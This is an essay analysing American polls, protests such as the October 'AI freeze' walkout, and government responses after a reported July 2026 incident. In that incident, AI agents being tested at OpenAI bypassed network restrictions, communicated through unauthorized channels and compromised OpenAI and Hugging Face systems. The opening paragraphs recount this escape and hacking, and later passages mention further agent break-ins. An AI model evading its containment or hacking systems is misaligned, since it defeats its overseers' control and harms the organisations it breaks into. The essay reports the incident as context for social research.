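In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed their network restrictions and communicated through unauthorized channels. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew at first what was happening. More reports of agents hacking into corporate networks followed. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out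 humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that it might.

The break-in was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse harm was possible. It also had an obvious culprit. The nuclear industry had presented Three Mile Island as a success for its safeguards, but OpenAI did not do that with the break-in. It called it a warning about increasingly capable agents.

But the harm was almost invisible. Nobody died or had to leave home, and television had no images like those of oil-covered seabirds to show. People could also draw different lessons from the incident. Someone who fears superintelligence saw AI systems escaping human control, while a security engineer may have seen a badly built test environment and wanted better containment rather than a pause.

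### What happened to public opinion

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The poll also found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) shows how much the wording of questions about AI affects the answers. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In mid-October, only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Because the questions differ, the 40-point gap doesn't show that people stopped worrying within a few weeks.

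Pollsters have asked three other questions more than once.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI (Pew, in Roser) | About 2 to 1 concerned, November 2021 | More than 5 to 1 concerned, June 2026 | AI chatbots came into wide use |
| Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA) | Roughly 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | The break-ins and the insiders' warnings |
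| Whether AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | The insiders' warnings |

Pew finished its interviews in June, so the largest change came before the break-ins. The three-point rise in September could easily be chance. If both polls had about 1,277 respondents, as the September one did, a gap that big would appear about one time in nine even if nobody had changed their mind.

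The steady 62% is the most important result, because the question is about losing control of AI and the break-in was a small example of that. A ten-point rise would almost certainly have shown up. But the question only covers whether AI *could* get out of control, so a voter who thought so in 2025 and became far more frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Two readings 14 months apart could also miss a fall followed by a recovery.

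People may have learned the narrower lesson from the break-ins. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger reported. There is no earlier reading to show how many of them thought so before July. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

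Opinion on AI shows signs of the kind of partisan split that followed Covid-19. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax". The Los Angeles Times reported that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In June, before the break-ins, Pew had found a seven-point gap between the parties on general concern. Because the questions differed, these results don't prove that the parties are moving apart, but Pew could find out by asking its June question again.

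### Who joined and who turned up

Internet searches would be a good measure of sudden interest, but the search figures that Trippenbach and colleagues published stop in 2025. They found that searches jumped in August of that year, after a teenager's suicide rather than an open letter, which fits the idea that people respond when a harm has a victim.

According to PauseAI's recruitment figures, sign-ups in 2026 rose most in September, when employees and executives were issuing warnings, about two months after the break-in. A person who quits a well-paid job out of fear may be easier to understand than a failure of network security.

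The extra volunteers did not produce noticeably larger crowds at first. Hundreds had marched in San Francisco on 11 July, before the break-in became public. On 17 September, with the insiders' warnings still in the news, about two dozen people gathered there (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning, which probably explains part of the difference. London's November march drew "hundreds", much like February's.

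The widest protest came on Tuesday 20 October, when a new American group, Irreplaceable, organised a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Its web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners that already had members and mailing lists, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race, which organises the San Francisco marches, also took part. Irreplaceable tries to win people over with quotations from Hubinger, Coxon and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and presents the Central Park march of 1982 as the example to follow.

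Protests took place in more than 50 cities, according to UA.News' *Протесты против развития ИИ прошли в более чем 50 городах США*, which cites France 24. The crowds seem to have been small. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of people at one campus. At a guess of 50 people at each of 50 sites, the total would be 2,500, which is five times the largest turnout claimed for any march about frontier AI.

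People walked out for different reasons. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, an engineering student complains about classmates who cheat with AI and worries about the climate, while another organiser wants a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Students in Tallahassee were most concerned about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that the head of the state teachers' union, speaking in Boston, asked for "educators, not ed-tech". No one quoted in these three reports mentioned the break-ins.

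An earlier walkout shows how much difference visible victims can make. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. A month later, students walked out of more than 3,000 American schools in a protest organised by the youth branch of the Women's March, one of Irreplaceable's partners in 2026. The method and one of the organisations were the same, but the 2018 protest reached about 60 times as many places. Students were also protesting about a danger they could imagine in their own classrooms, and the campaign for gun control was already decades old.

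People who worry about AI may also feel that they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job and brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

### The reaction of governments and companies

Officials and executives reacted more visibly than the public did. By October, the heads of leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had announced the White House accord and set up an AI task force even though he dismissed the warnings. By the end of November, the British prime minister had made AI safety the main goal of his G20 year.

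This is roughly what we would expect from the theory, since it deals mainly with the attention of people in power. People in power also had more direct reasons to react. A company that has been hacked, or whose own product did the hacking, has a problem whether or not the public protests. Congress, which answers to voters more than to engineers, had passed no law to limit frontier AI by early October. The accord states no penalty for a company that breaks it.

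### What five months can show

The evidence so far gives some support to the view that people are concerned but unorganised. Belief in the danger hardly changed, yet protest spread to more than 50 cities once groups that already had members called for it. Three Mile Island and the Italian referendum also support this view, since in both cases campaigners were already organised when the accident happened. The walkout is harder to reconcile with the view that minor divisions are the main obstacle, because the crowds still seem to have been small even though nurses, climate activists and people who fear extinction all backed one demand.

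However, the people who walked out mostly talked about jobs, schools and surveillance, which also fits both the view that extinction is the wrong message and the view that the public doubts the danger. Sceptics would expect turnout to rise after serious damage that nobody could blame on misuse or poor security. The July break-in wasn't a fair test of this, because it did little lasting damage that the public could see and many people can blame it on poor security.

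It is also too early to judge, because Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which here means until July 2028. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event seldom changes policy, and change more often follows several similar events. The break-ins, the insiders' warnings and an election campaign also came so close together that nobody can separate their effects on the public.

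Better turnout counts would help more than another poll about general concern. If Irreplaceable holds a second walkout, it could publish the turnout at every site and ask a sample of attendees why they came. A rise from 50 to 500 people per site after another break-in would be hard to explain without that accident, especially if most of those asked gave it as their reason.
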